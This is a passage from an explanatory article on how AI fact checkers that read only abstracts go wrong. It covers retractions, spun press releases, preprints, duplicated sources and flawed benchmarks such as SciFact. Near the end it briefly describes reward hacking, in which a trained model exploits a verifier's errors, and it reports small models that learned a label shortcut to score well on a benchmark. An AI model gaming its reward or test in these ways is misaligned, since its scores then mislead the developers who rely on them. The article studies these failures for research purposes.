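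A fact checker should mark the claim "People assigned to the Mediterranean diet in PREDIMED had fewer cardiovascular events" as supported and cite the 2018 paper. The claim "PREDIMED assigned all its participants at random" is refuted, although a verifier that reads only the 2013 abstract would call it supported.

The claim "A Mediterranean diet reduces cardiovascular events in people at high risk" is harder to judge. The 2013 conclusion matches it almost word for word. The 2018 abstract still contains evidence for it, from the roughly 5,900 people who remained after the investigators left out the doubtful assignments, but the investigators no longer draw the causal conclusion. On that abstract alone, "not enough information" is the safer verdict, with a note that the trial points towards a benefit. Other trials could justify a firmer answer.

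The 2013 abstract still circulates with its original wording. On the medical literature site QxMD, the only sign of the retraction is the phrase "Retracted Publication" in a list of labels above the title. A tool that returns only titles and abstracts would omit that label. A verifier that finds both versions could also mistake them for two trials that agree, when they describe the same participants.

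### The right verdict after a retraction

A retraction withdraws a paper as evidence, but it doesn't mean that every statement in it is false. Journals retract papers for many reasons, including fabricated data, honest mistakes and plagiarism. A plagiarised paper may report a correct result that someone else found first. PubMed labels all these retractions the same way because NLM does not distinguish between them, but the Retraction Watch data includes reasons.

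A verifier should therefore set the retracted paper aside and judge the claim on the remaining evidence. If nothing relevant remains, the verdict should be "not enough information", and the explanation should mention the retraction. A verdict of "refuted" requires evidence against the claim. For example, the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is refuted because large studies found no link, and it would still be refuted if *The Lancet* had never retracted Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper.

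Claims about the paper itself are an exception. "A 2013 trial reported that the Mediterranean diet reduced cardiovascular events" is still true, and the retracted paper is the proper source for it, provided the verifier notes the retraction. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) makes the same distinction. It proposes a score for AI systems that do research, which would penalise them for using retracted work as support without a warning, but not for discussing it neutrally.

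### Corrections are harder to handle

A correction changes part of a paper without retracting it. If the error is in the abstract, the publisher is responsible for updating the PubMed record. If it is in the body of the paper, such as in a table of adverse events, PubMed links the correction notice to the record, but the abstract stays the same.

Suppose a trial report lists 10 kidney injuries among patients on a drug, and the journal later corrects the number to 30. If the abstract never mentioned kidneys, the correction won't change it, and a verifier with abstract-only access could find the new number only by following the link to the correction notice. If the correction instead changed the hazard ratio in the abstract, a verifier that queried PubMed after the publisher updated the record would get the new figure, but one using an older stored copy would still have the old one.

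A verifier has to read each correction notice and decide whether the change affects the claim, rather than discard every corrected paper. PubMed uses the same label, "Erratum in", for a misspelled author's name and for an error that changes a trial's result. The label also covers partial retractions, in which a journal withdraws a single figure or table. NLM used to give these their own label and a warning banner, but now treats them as ordinary corrections. Judging the notices is a reasonable task for a language model because they are usually short.

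A program that checks only for retractions would miss expressions of concern, such as the 2025 notice on Study 329. PubMed links these notices to the papers concerned, while the Retraction Watch file covers corrections and expressions of concern less completely than retractions.

### Looking up the status

Since models recall retractions poorly, a verifier should look up each paper's status before using the paper. A verifier that already queries PubMed only needs to request the publication type and linked notices along with the abstract. It can also compare the paper's DOI or PubMed ID with the Retraction Watch file. Both checks work for paywalled papers because neither requires the full text. The verifier should check the status when it judges the claim, because a stored status, like a stored abstract, can go out of date.

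Tay recommends excluding retracted papers from search results by default. If a user wants to see them, ordinary code should add the word "retracted" to each citation, so that the warning doesn't depend on the language model. For an uploaded PDF, Tay suggests that the program extract the DOI and look it up, since the file may not be marked as retracted.

Predicting whether a paper will be retracted is less certain than checking whether it already has been. In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate a paper's risk of retraction from its title, abstract, authors and journal. Its average F1 score was 76 out of 100, well above those of the general models they tested. These estimates could help an editor assess a new manuscript. If a journal has already retracted a paper, a verifier can read PubMed's label, which Chen and colleagues used as the correct answer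 in their training data. They also found that information about authors and journals can bias the predictions, so the model might flag a sound paper by a little-known team.

Lookups miss some retractions. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, avoids calling its database comprehensive, because finding and checking every retraction by hand would take more resources than anyone has. A preprint usually has a different DOI from the journal article, so a search for the preprint's DOI may not turn up the article's retraction. Lookups also can't reveal a problem that a journal hasn't acted on. PREDIMED was retracted five years after it appeared, and until then a lookup in any database would have correctly shown no retraction.

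## What goes wrong when the source is a press release or a preprint?

A verifier that searches the open web often judges a claim from something other than the paper, such as a university's press release, a news story based on that release, or a preprint, which is a version of the paper posted publicly before peer review. These are usually free to read, but a release can claim more than the paper does, and a preprint can differ from the version a journal later accepts. The documents also tend to repeat one another, so the verifier can mistake one trial for several.

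### Why a search finds substitutes

When a trial report is behind a paywall, a search tool can usually read only the abstract. The university's press release is free in full, and press offices also post releases on EurekAlert, a free online database. The release may also match a user's query better than the abstract does. Releases are written in everyday words, which most people also use when they check a health claim, and these people often saw the claim in a news story that took its wording from the release.

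Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with medical claims, but AI tools favour free copies in other areas. Tow Center's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports that these tools cited syndicated and copied versions of news articles. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten language models. Depending on the model, 77–92% of the references that existed were open access, compared with 50–55% of the literature.

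Some AI research agents read only open-access papers. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes one and cites 2018 figures showing that more than 80% of papers in tropical medicine were open access, compared with fewer than 10% in pharmacy. The shares have probably risen since, but a search limited to free documents will still find far more of the original papers in some fields than in others.

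### Releases that go further than the paper

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with its journal article and with any national news coverage, 668 stories in all. A release counted as exaggerated only if it went further than the article, so overstatements already in the article did not count.

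| Type of exaggeration | Releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than in the article | 40% of 213 | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim, from a correlational study | 33% of 182 | 81% | 18% |
| Stronger inference to humans, from research on animals, cells or simulations | 36% of 105 | 86% | 10% |

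On the scale that Sumner and colleagues used for causal claims, "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is correlational, and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" is fully causal. An observational study can usually justify only the correlational claim. If the press release contains the causal claim, a verifier that reads the release will mark it as "supported", even though it does not appear in the paper.

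This causes the most trouble when a verifier checks a news story. Ninety-two stories were based on releases with an exaggerated causal claim, and 169 were based on releases without one. At the rates in the table, about 75 stories in the first group and 30 in the second contained an exaggerated causal claim. So for roughly seven in ten of the exaggerated stories, the release would appear to confirm the exaggeration.

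Press offices seem to gain little by exaggerating. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% got news coverage, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that was not significant. Releases with a caveat about causation got coverage at least as often as those without one (69% against 51%, with a confidence interval that just included zero).

*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that such claims became less common after the 2014 study. The 33% in the table may therefore be too high for newer releases, but a search can still return older ones.

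### Releases about clinical trials

In press releases about randomised trials, the exaggeration often starts in the abstract. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) examined 70 releases on EurekAlert and the conclusions of the matching abstracts for spin. Spin appeared in 26 of the 28 releases whose abstract had spin in its conclusion, but in only 7 of the other 42. The two readers agreed only moderately on what counted as spin (average kappa 0.56), but their disagreements are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

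Yavchitz and colleagues also measured how the releases changed readers' impressions. One pair of assessors judged each treatment from the full article, and another pair judged it from the release alone.

| Judgement of the treatment | From the full article | From the press release |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 38 | 55 |
| Neutral | 18 | 2 |
| Not beneficial | 14 | 13 |

Nearly all the neutral results disappeared. The assessors overestimated the benefit from 19 of the 70 press releases, 16 of which described trials with fewer than 112 participants. The releases often lacked the information needed to correct these overestimates. Twenty-nine gave no numbers for the primary outcome, only 24 mentioned safety, and 10 mentioned the study's limitations.

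A verifier that has the abstract can at least compare its conclusion with a confidence interval, if it includes one. The verifier can't do this with a press release that describes the result only in words. In that case, the right verdict on a claim that a treatment works will often be "not enough information", even if the release states the claim outright.

### Preprints mostly hold up

Preprints are much better substitutes because they are usually complete papers with methods and tables. *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints vs Peer-reviewed Journal Articles* (Janda, Khetpal and colleagues, 2022) compared 547 clinical preprints from September 2020 with their journal versions. The numerical results for the primary outcome were identical in 81% of pairs, and the interpretation was the same or similar in 96%. Among the 101 pairs whose results differed, the effect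 changed direction or gained or lost statistical significance in only 5. Most of the other differences were small changes in the estimate.

Most of those studies were observational, but the findings for trials are similar. In *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found substantial differences in 65 of 119 pairs (55%). The primary result differed in 33, usually because the investigators had changed the statistical analysis, but the typical change in the effect was about 1% or less. The conclusion changed in two trials, and in one of them the authors had withdrawn the preprint because of errors in the analysis.

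*Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* (Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues, 2024) found that no conclusions changed between preprint and journal article in 109 trials of COVID-19 drugs. The study left out 13 trials whose preprints reported only an interim analysis, and these are the most likely to change later.

A press release can closely match the journal article that follows, as it did for RECOVERY, a large British trial of COVID-19 treatments. On June 16, 2020, its investigators announced in a press release that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduced deaths by a third in patients on ventilators (rate ratio 0.65) and by a fifth in those receiving only oxygen (0.80). They found no benefit in patients who needed neither (1.22). The preprint, six days later, gave the same three ratios. The abstract in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in July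 gave 0.64, 0.82 and 1.19.

As Bai and colleagues note, dexamethasone became standard care before the journal version of the trial appeared. A verifier that excluded press releases and preprints would have had no answer for a month about a drug that was saving lives. Using the release would still have required close reading, because "Dexamethasone cuts COVID-19 deaths by a third" is true only of patients on ventilators. The reduction across the whole trial was 17%.

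### Where preprints are less reliable

Claims about secondary outcomes and subgroups are less secure than claims about the main result. In the trials that Bai and colleagues compared, secondary outcomes changed in 24% and subgroup analyses in 17%. A verifier that reads only abstracts also depends on which results the authors include there. *An evaluation of the preprints* produced early in the 2022 mpox emergency found that the published abstract highlighted different results in 25 of 60 studies. Authors more often added results than removed them.

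Some comparisons have found more changes. Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues (2020) looked at studies from the first months of the pandemic in *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*. According to Davidson and colleagues, that comparison found significant changes in results and abstract conclusions in 55% of 66 pairs. The unusual haste of research at the time may explain part of the gap, but so may a different threshold for what counts as a change.

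All these comparisons leave out preprints that no journal published, and those are probably worse. In Janda and colleagues' initial sample, 77% of preprints had reached a journal after two years. If 96% of those kept their interpretation, about 74% of all the preprints reached a journal with their interpretation unchanged. The other 26% were not necessarily wrong, but nobody had confirmed them in this way.

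Bai and colleagues found that trials with a low risk of bias reached a journal about three times as fast as those with a high risk. AJMC's *Most COVID-19 RCT Abstracts Posted to medRxiv Published After 1 Year* (2023) describes a study that found the abstracts of unpublished trial preprints were less complete and had more spin. A verifier can't know whether a new preprint will be published. If the preprint is a year or two old, the verifier can look for a journal version and treat the lack of one as a mild warning.

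A weak preprint can do harm before anyone corrects it. Davidson and colleagues describe two small, biased preprints that wrongly presented smoking as protective against COVID-19. The preprints received wide media coverage, and nicotine purchases then surged in some countries.

### Conference abstracts

Researchers often present a trial at a conference before they finish analysing it, and the conference publishes an abstract that usually hasn't had full peer review. These abstracts change more than preprints do. According to *Dependability of results in conference abstracts of randomized controlled trials in ophthalmology*, studies in orthopaedics, cardiology, paediatrics and other fields found that results differed between the conference abstract and the full publication for 40–60% of trial reports.

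Many of these differences would not change a verdict. *Assessment of reporting quality of conference abstracts in sports injury prevention* found that authors mostly added or deleted data and rarely replaced the results completely. A veterinary survey listed in *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* found major differences, meaning inconsistent main results and conclusions, in 7% of cases. About half of those could have affected treatment.

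A conference abstract reads much like a journal abstract, so a verifier needs to know where an abstract was published. Otherwise, the verifier might treat an interim result as final, or count the conference abstract and the later paper as two trials.

### One trial that looks like three

Yavchitz and colleagues followed 41 trials from abstract to press release to news story. Of the 17 abstracts with spin, 16 had a press release and a news story with the same spin. A verifier that retrieved all three documents would find them in agreement whether or not the claim was true, because all three are based on the same trial.

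A verifier can become much too confident if it treats a trial's abstract, press release and news coverage as independent evidence. Suppose it starts with even odds on a claim, and a supportive trial report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. After one report, the odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Counting the abstract, the release and a news story separately multiplies the odds by three each time, giving 27 to 1, or 96%. The probability should stay at about 75%, because all three describe the same trial.

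Some language models behave as if they were doing this arithmetic, though they don't do it explicitly. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on false claims about invented people, so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge. Each prompt included one or more news reports that repeated the claim, attributed to different invented outlets. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

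| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Copies of a report strongly influenced the two small models, but ten copies persuaded both less often than three did. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not significantly more likely to accept a claim from three identical copies than from one report, but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. Journalists usually reword a press release, so the reworded reports are the more realistic case. When a note was added that these reports were rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepted 36% of the claims.

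The test conditions were artificial. The models had little besides the reports to go on, so they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. A medical verifier usually has some background information about the drug, and newer models may handle copies more carefully.

But a newer model, GPT-5.5, made a related error with real trials in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*. One claim was that erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines in adults with episodic migraine. The model already had the main report of a trial called STRIVE. It then had to choose between a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of ARISE, a separate trial, and it correctly chose ARISE as the independent evidence in all ten attempts. In five separate runs, the model received the later STRIVE paper and had to weigh the evidence, and each time it counted that paper as independent corroboration.

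GPT-5.5 made the same error with a drug for asthma and another for kidney disease. It handled exact repeats correctly, so the problem was with different papers from one trial. In two further comparisons, the researchers added study identifiers and told the model to combine evidence by trial. The error fell from four runs in five to none, and the model still counted the independent trial. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, still made the error in every run.

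Grouping documents by trial is better than discarding all but one, because a later paper may contain safety data that the first one lacked. But the verifier has to know which documents describe the same trial. Trial papers often include a registration number, but only 36 of the 70 press releases that Yavchitz and colleagues studied had a direct link or a full reference to the article. *Building a synthesis-ready research ecosystem* notes that preprints can also be hard to match, because titles sometimes change before publication and databases can be slow to link a preprint to its published version.

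Comparing the wording helps only with near-copies. Metales and colleagues used a program that linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original article, but none of the rewrites by three language models. They also developed a test based on the names in each report, which recognised most of the models' rewrites but only 17% of real articles derived from the same source.

### Do models trust a paper more than a release?

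Very little research addresses this question, and no published study seems to have tested how language models weigh a press release or preprint against a journal paper that contradicts it.

The closest work, *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), studies other kinds of sources. It tested 13 open models on conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, with each version attributed to a different source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. A university press office is also an institution, so models may treat its releases as fairly credible, but this is a guess.

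Repetition reversed the models' preference for a government agency over social media users. When two users gave one version and the agency gave the other, all 13 models shifted towards the users' version if the prompt printed it twice. They did the same when both copies came from a single user. When the prompt printed that version once and listed both users above it, the models mostly stayed with the agency's version. The repeated text seems to have mattered more than the number of users who gave it.

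Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. A verifier could therefore favor an exaggerated press release over a journal paper if the search also returns several news stories that repeat the release. The models in this experiment had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so a verifier that reasons about its sources may do better.

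## Why do abstract-only fact checkers score well on benchmarks?

Researchers often test biomedical verifiers on SciFact, a benchmark that grades each verdict by whether it fits a paper's abstract. If the abstract overstates what the paper found, a verifier that accepts the overstatement is marked correct. Some other benchmarks have stricter labels, but they can't measure how often abstracts are misleading either.

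### How SciFact sets its labels

Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, built SciFact from sentences in which one scientific paper cites another. Annotators rewrote these sentences as short claims, such as "Rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies", without seeing the cited paper's abstract. Authors mostly cite papers that agree with them, so an expert in language processing also wrote negated versions of some claims. Other annotators then read each claim beside the cited abstract and labelled the abstract as supporting the claim, refuting it or giving no information. If they chose supporting or refuting, they had to mark the sentences that justified the label. The benchmark has 1,409 claims and a collection of 5,183 abstracts.

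Wadden and colleagues didn't label whether claims are true, because they said that would take "a systematic review by a team of experts". They chose the simpler task of labelling pairs of claims and abstracts. They left out the full papers because abstracts are quicker to annotate, more than 60% of the abstracts contained the evidence, and earlier attempts to annotate whole documents had produced low agreement.

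A reader wants the correct label for a claim *c* against the full work *r*, but SciFact labels *c* against the abstract *e*. A verifier that judges *c* against *e* well will match SciFact's label even if *e* misrepresents *r*. For example, under SciFact's rules, an annotator would label the Study 329 abstract as supporting the claim that paroxetine is well tolerated by teenagers with depression. A verifier that returned "refuted" because it had read about the serious adverse events in the full paper would be marked wrong.

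Suppose that reading the full paper instead of only the abstract changes the correct verdict on 10 of 100 claims. On a benchmark like SciFact, whose labels are based on abstracts, a verifier that judges every abstract correctly would score 100%, though only 90% of its verdicts would be right about the full papers. A verifier that judges every full paper correctly would score 90%, so the benchmark would rank the less accurate verifier higher.

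One of SciFact's examples relies heavily on the authors' wording. The claim is that diets low in saturated fat harm infants' development, and the sentence that refutes it says that neurological development in the diet group was "at least as good as" in the control group. That may well be correct, but the fulvestrant abstract used nearly the same phrase, which there depended on a margin that the abstract didn't give. SciFact's annotators were not asked to check for such a margin.

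Wadden and colleagues did not compare SciFact's labels with the full papers, so it is unknown how many labels would change. Fewer would probably change than in a set of drug trials, because SciFact also covers a lot of laboratory research, where the main finding is often enough to check a claim.

The "no information" label has a similar weakness. Annotators found no evidence in 37% of the cited abstracts. Unless the citing authors were mistaken, many of those papers contain the evidence outside the abstract. A verifier that found it there would be marked wrong.

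### SciTance and reversed claims

*Zero-shot Scientific Claim Verification Using LLMs and Citation Text* (Alvarez, Bennett and Wang, 2024) introduces a second benchmark, SciTance, built from the citing sentences behind SciFact's claims. It has 656 sentences, each paired with an abstract. The abstract supports the sentence in 251 cases, contradicts it in 225 and doesn't give enough information in 180. The labels for the first and last groups come from SciFact's annotators. To get contradicted sentences, Alvarez and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reverse supported ones with as few changes as possible. For example, it changed "90%" to "10%" in a sentence about the share of sudden infant deaths that occur before six months of age.

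A verifier can catch a reversal like this by comparing the sentence with the abstract. Overstated clinical claims usually agree with the abstract, so this comparison usually misses them. In SciFact or SciTance, a claim taken from a spun abstract would be labeled "supports", so neither benchmark tests whether a verifier can reject it. This limitation also applies when developers use SciTance to test verifiers that open the full paper, as Sadeghi and colleagues did.

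Fact checkers can get some of the answers right without any evidence. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 88 on the supported and contradicted sentences when it had the abstracts and 70 when it had only the sentences, while guessing would give about 50. Even without the abstracts, GPT-4 could often tell a real sentence from a reversed one, presumably from what it already knew or from which version sounded more plausible.

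### Is finding the right paper the main problem?

Saglain's October 2026 experiment, whose search results were described earlier, tested two small Gemini models on the same 100 claims under four conditions and also measured how often their verdicts matched SciFact's labels.

| What the model had | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| No search tool | 55% | 59% |
| Results of one search using the claim's own words | 53% | 49% |
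| Results of searches it wrote itself | 62% | 62% |
| The abstracts that SciFact lists | 86% | 79% |

Saglain concludes that retrieval, not reasoning, is the main bottleneck, but this holds only for labels defined by abstracts. In the last condition, the model reads the same text that the annotators read, so 86% measures how often it agrees with them about that text. If an abstract misrepresents its paper, retrieving it more reliably will make a wrong verdict more likely.

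Even within the benchmark, most of the gap comes from the 36 claims that SciFact labels as lacking evidence. The two models got 28 and 31 of these right with the listed abstracts, but only 12 and 15 when they did their own searches (counts calculated from the published rates). This difference accounts for 16 of the 24 points between the older model's two scores and 16 of the 17 points between the newer model's. On the other 64 claims, the newer model was right 48 times with the listed abstracts and 47 times with its own searches.

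For those 36 claims, SciFact's label means only that the cited abstract lacks the evidence. A model that searches all of PubMed may find another paper that settles the claim, and Saglain acknowledges that some apparent errors may arise this way. Others will come from overconfidence. Determining how much of the gap is a retrieval problem would require checking each verdict against the papers the model found.

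Accuracy scores also don't show whether a model's citations are relevant. The models did about as well without a search tool as with a single search, even though almost none of the papers they cited from memory were relevant. For a claim about headache and cognitive impairment, one cited paper was about access to appointments at a health centre. A program that checks only whether a PubMed number exists would have accepted 98% of the citations from memory. When the models wrote their own searches, about two-thirds of their citations were relevant.

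### A shortcut to "not enough information"

*Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (Kumar, June 2026) found that some models score well on SciFact without learning to judge evidence. The study trained small models on SciFact, giving them the sentences annotators had marked as evidence instead of the whole abstract. Claims labelled "not enough information" have no marked sentences, so the evidence field was empty in all 243 training examples with that label. The models learned to return the label whenever the field was empty, which gave them an F1 score of 100 for it on the test claims.

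The shortcut failed on HealthVer, a benchmark of health claims that pairs undecided claims with relevant but inconclusive text. The same models' F1 for "not enough information" fell to between 0.3 and 27.5 on that benchmark.

The shortcut also affects how models rank. Mistral 7B, one of the trained models, beat GPT-4o on SciFact, with an average F1 across the three labels of 88.4 to GPT-4o's 85.6. If Mistral had equalled GPT-4o's 82.3 on the undecided claims, its average would have been 82.5. GPT-4o hadn't been trained on SciFact and seems to have used background knowledge to label some of these claims. It marked "Statins increase blood cholesterol" as refuted, which is correct because statins lower cholesterol, but SciFact's label is "not enough information".

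This way of preparing the data creates the empty fields, which the benchmark does not require. SciFact's undecided claims do have cited abstracts, and Wadden and colleagues gave their own model the sentences from those abstracts that were most similar to the claim. Saglain's models also received the cited abstracts, so the shortcut does not explain their scores. But a verifier that had learned the shortcut would do badly on clinical claims, where it needs to abstain when an abstract discusses the right drug but omits the primary result.

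### HealthFC: labels from medical experts

*HealthFC* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2023) uses 750 health claims and their verdicts from Medizin Transparent, a fact-checking site run by the Austrian branch of Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. For each claim, the site's team searches several research databases for systematic reviews and, if there are none, uses as many informative individual studies as it can find. At least two people check the quality of the studies, and a medical professional checks the summary. Supported and refuted claims also get a rating for the strength of the evidence.

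These labels describe what the evidence shows about a claim, so a verifier that relied on one spun abstract could be marked wrong. The experts left 423 of the 750 claims (56%) undecided, either because they found no relevant studies or because the studies were too poor. A verifier that returned "supported" whenever it found a favourable abstract would therefore score badly.

Each claim in HealthFC comes with a fact-checking article in which experts have already weighed the studies. A model that reads this article only has to understand its conclusion. To test abstract-only access, researchers have to withhold the article and make the verifier search for evidence itself. Barone and colleagues did this with their pipeline, which reads PubMed abstracts. They report F1 gains of up to 3.43% over earlier systems across HealthFC and two other benchmarks.

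HealthFC is a better test than SciFact, but a wrong verdict could still mean that the search failed, the model misread an abstract, or the abstract was misleading. The label may also be out of date, because HealthFC reflects the evidence up to the end of 2022. Its most common topics are dietary supplements and nutrition, so it probably has few claims about a drug's side effects in one group of patients.

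### Benchmarks built on systematic reviews

Other benchmarks take their answers from systematic reviews, whose authors normally read the full papers and assess each study's risk of bias. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions based on findings from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, and models can also answer that the effect is uncertain or the data insufficient. Models receive the studies behind the review's finding, with full text for 114 of the 329 articles and abstracts for the rest.

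The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, answered 62.4% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was lower when the review's authors had rated the evidence less certain. Polzak and colleagues found that every model lacked scepticism towards low-quality findings.

This benchmark comes close to testing whether abstracts mislead, but its creators removed many of the most useful cases. They kept a question only if the available texts gave numerical results for studies with at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis. The most common reason for discarding a question was that the abstracts left out the outcome or gave no clear statistics for it, which is where a verifier that reads only abstracts is most likely to fail. Ha and colleagues filtered the meta-analyses for their benchmark, MedMeta, in a similar way. Such filters make sense for testing whether models can combine evidence, but they make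 abstracts look more sufficient than they are.

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, had GPT-4o write questions and answers from the abstracts of 8,533 Cochrane reviews. GPT-5 answered 67.8% correctly without any documents. It did much better when the answer was "yes" (F1 of 0.80) than when it was "no evidence" (0.33). On a set of questions it had missed, giving it the review's own abstract raised its accuracy to 79%, while giving it the three most relevant other abstracts from PubMed raised it to only 23%. The 23% is closer to what a verifier would get when nobody has reviewed the evidence. As with SciFact, if a review's abstract overstates its findings, the answer key does too.

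| Benchmark | What the correct answer describes | What the model reads | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, in Saglain's test | The cited abstract | The same abstract | 86% |
| SciTance, Alvarez and colleagues | The cited abstract | The same abstract | F1 of 80 |
| MedEvidence, Polzak and colleagues | A finding of a Cochrane review | Abstracts, and some full papers | 62% |
| MedMeta, Ha and colleagues | The conclusion of a meta-analysis | Abstracts | 3.17 out of 5 |
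| Cochrane questions, Wang and Chen | The abstract of a Cochrane review | Only the question | 68% |

The drop from 86% to 62% doesn't measure how much abstracts mislead, because MedEvidence has five possible answers instead of three and its questions often require a model to combine several studies. The scores in the last three rows also come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well do better.

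### What a suitable test needs

A test of abstract-only access would give the verifier only the abstract but grade its verdict against the full paper, the safety data and the paper's current status. Each claim would need two labels, one from an annotator who reads only the abstract and one from an annotator who reads everything. Claims discussed in earlier sections show how the two labels can differ.

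| Claim | Label from the abstract | Label from the full evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine is well tolerated by teenagers with depression | Supported | Refuted |
| Prasugrel is a better choice than clopidogrel for heart attack patients who have had a stroke | Not enough information | Refuted |
| PREDIMED assigned all its participants at random (2013 abstract) | Supported | Refuted |
| Prasugrel prevents more heart attacks than clopidogrel in heart attack patients | Supported | Supported |

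If each claim had one label based on the abstract and another based on the full evidence, researchers could separate two kinds of error. When a verdict differs from the abstract-based label, the verifier has misinterpreted the abstract. When a verdict matches that label but differs from the one based on the full evidence, the error comes from relying on a misleading abstract.

The main result should be how often the verifier returns "supported" for claims that the full evidence does not support. Overall accuracy would hide this because such claims are a minority. If the abstract and the full evidence lead to different labels for one claim in ten, a sample of 100 would contain about 10 of these claims. If the verifier wrongly returned "supported" for 5 of them, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. With 100 such claims and the same proportion of errors, the range would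 narrow to about 40% to 60%. A test would therefore need either a thousand claims or a deliberate search for papers whose abstracts leave out something important.

The benchmark would also need abstracts that accurately report successful trials. Otherwise, a verifier could get a perfect score by returning "not enough information" for every claim. Researchers should report both how many valid claims the verifier supports and how many invalid ones it accepts.

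In a test of abstract-only access, each claim should name the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome, so that the two labels don't differ merely because annotators understood the claim differently. In *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025), five clinical experts judged health claims from Reddit using ten trial abstracts that a program had retrieved for each claim. In the final round, which covered only five claims, the experts barely agreed on the verdicts (kappa 0.124, compared with 0.75 for SciFact's labels), and in 20 of the 25 judgements they found none of the abstracts relevant. Earlier, they had disagreed about what one patient meant by herbs "regulating the cycle".

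Annotators would have to read the supplements as well as the paper to find the safety data, and they should look up the planned primary outcome in the trial's registration or protocol. They would also have to check for retractions, corrections and expressions of concern, and record when they checked, because a later notice can make a label wrong. The sample should include trials published after the models' training data ended. A model's training data may already include the problems with Study 329, and a correct verdict would then be weak evidence of how the model handles an unfamiliar abstract.

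None of the benchmarks described above does all this, and new work still relies on abstracts. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (November 2026) reuses SciFact's claims and abstracts. *BioDivergence* (2026), unlike SciFact, separates direct contradictions between papers from those that depend on context, but its claims also come from abstracts.

*Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) says the field still needs full-text benchmarks with a label for each claim. The paper combines five existing benchmarks, including SciFact and HealthVer, into 14,274 pairs of claims and articles. The large models tested on these pairs, from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-5, all averaged between 72% and 74%. Two annotators reviewed 200 errors by the paper's own small models and judged that in 139 cases the model's answer was acceptable or the claim was badly written. With scores this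 close and labels this noisy, it is hard to tell which verifier is better, even at reading abstracts.

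## What happens when the verdict is used as a training reward?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to the same question, and a scoring program gives each one a number called the reward. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. Software can often check answers exactly in mathematics and programming but not in medical text, so some developers take the reward from a search-augmented verifier. Using a wrong verdict as a reward changes the model, so the error can affect all its later answers on similar questions rather than just misleading the reader who sees that verdict.

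Most of the projects described below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question, so only differences between those answers matter. A verifier that overscores all of them equally does no harm, but one that scores a worse answer above a better one does.

Developers can train the verifier itself by rewarding it when its verdict matches a known label, but it then learns whatever errors the labels contain. They can also use a finished verifier to reward another model that writes medical answers. That model can learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

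### How BioCheck Agent learns to check claims

BioCheck Agent, which Wang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, is a verifier trained entirely on abstracts. It runs on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and can search PubMed up to five times per claim. Each search returns the titles and abstracts of at most five papers. It then writes a report that lists supporting and refuting papers, quotes a sentence from each abstract and ends with a verdict. Wang and colleagues trained it on about 500 SciFact claims labelled as supported or refuted based on paper abstracts.

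During training, the model wrote eight reports for each claim. Each report's reward was:

reward = label + 0.5 × search + evidence − hallucination

The label term is 1 if the verdict matches SciFact's and 0 otherwise. The search term is the share of PubMed queries that use "AND" or "OR", which encourages the model to combine keywords. The hallucination term is the share of listed papers with an invented PubMed ID or an inaccurate quotation.

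For the evidence term, an untrained copy of Qwen3.5-4B reads each listed abstract and estimates the probability *s* that it supports the claim (or refutes it, if the report lists it as refuting evidence). A probability of 0.5 or less counts as zero. For *N* abstracts on one side, the score is:

average of *s* × (1 − e^(−*N*))

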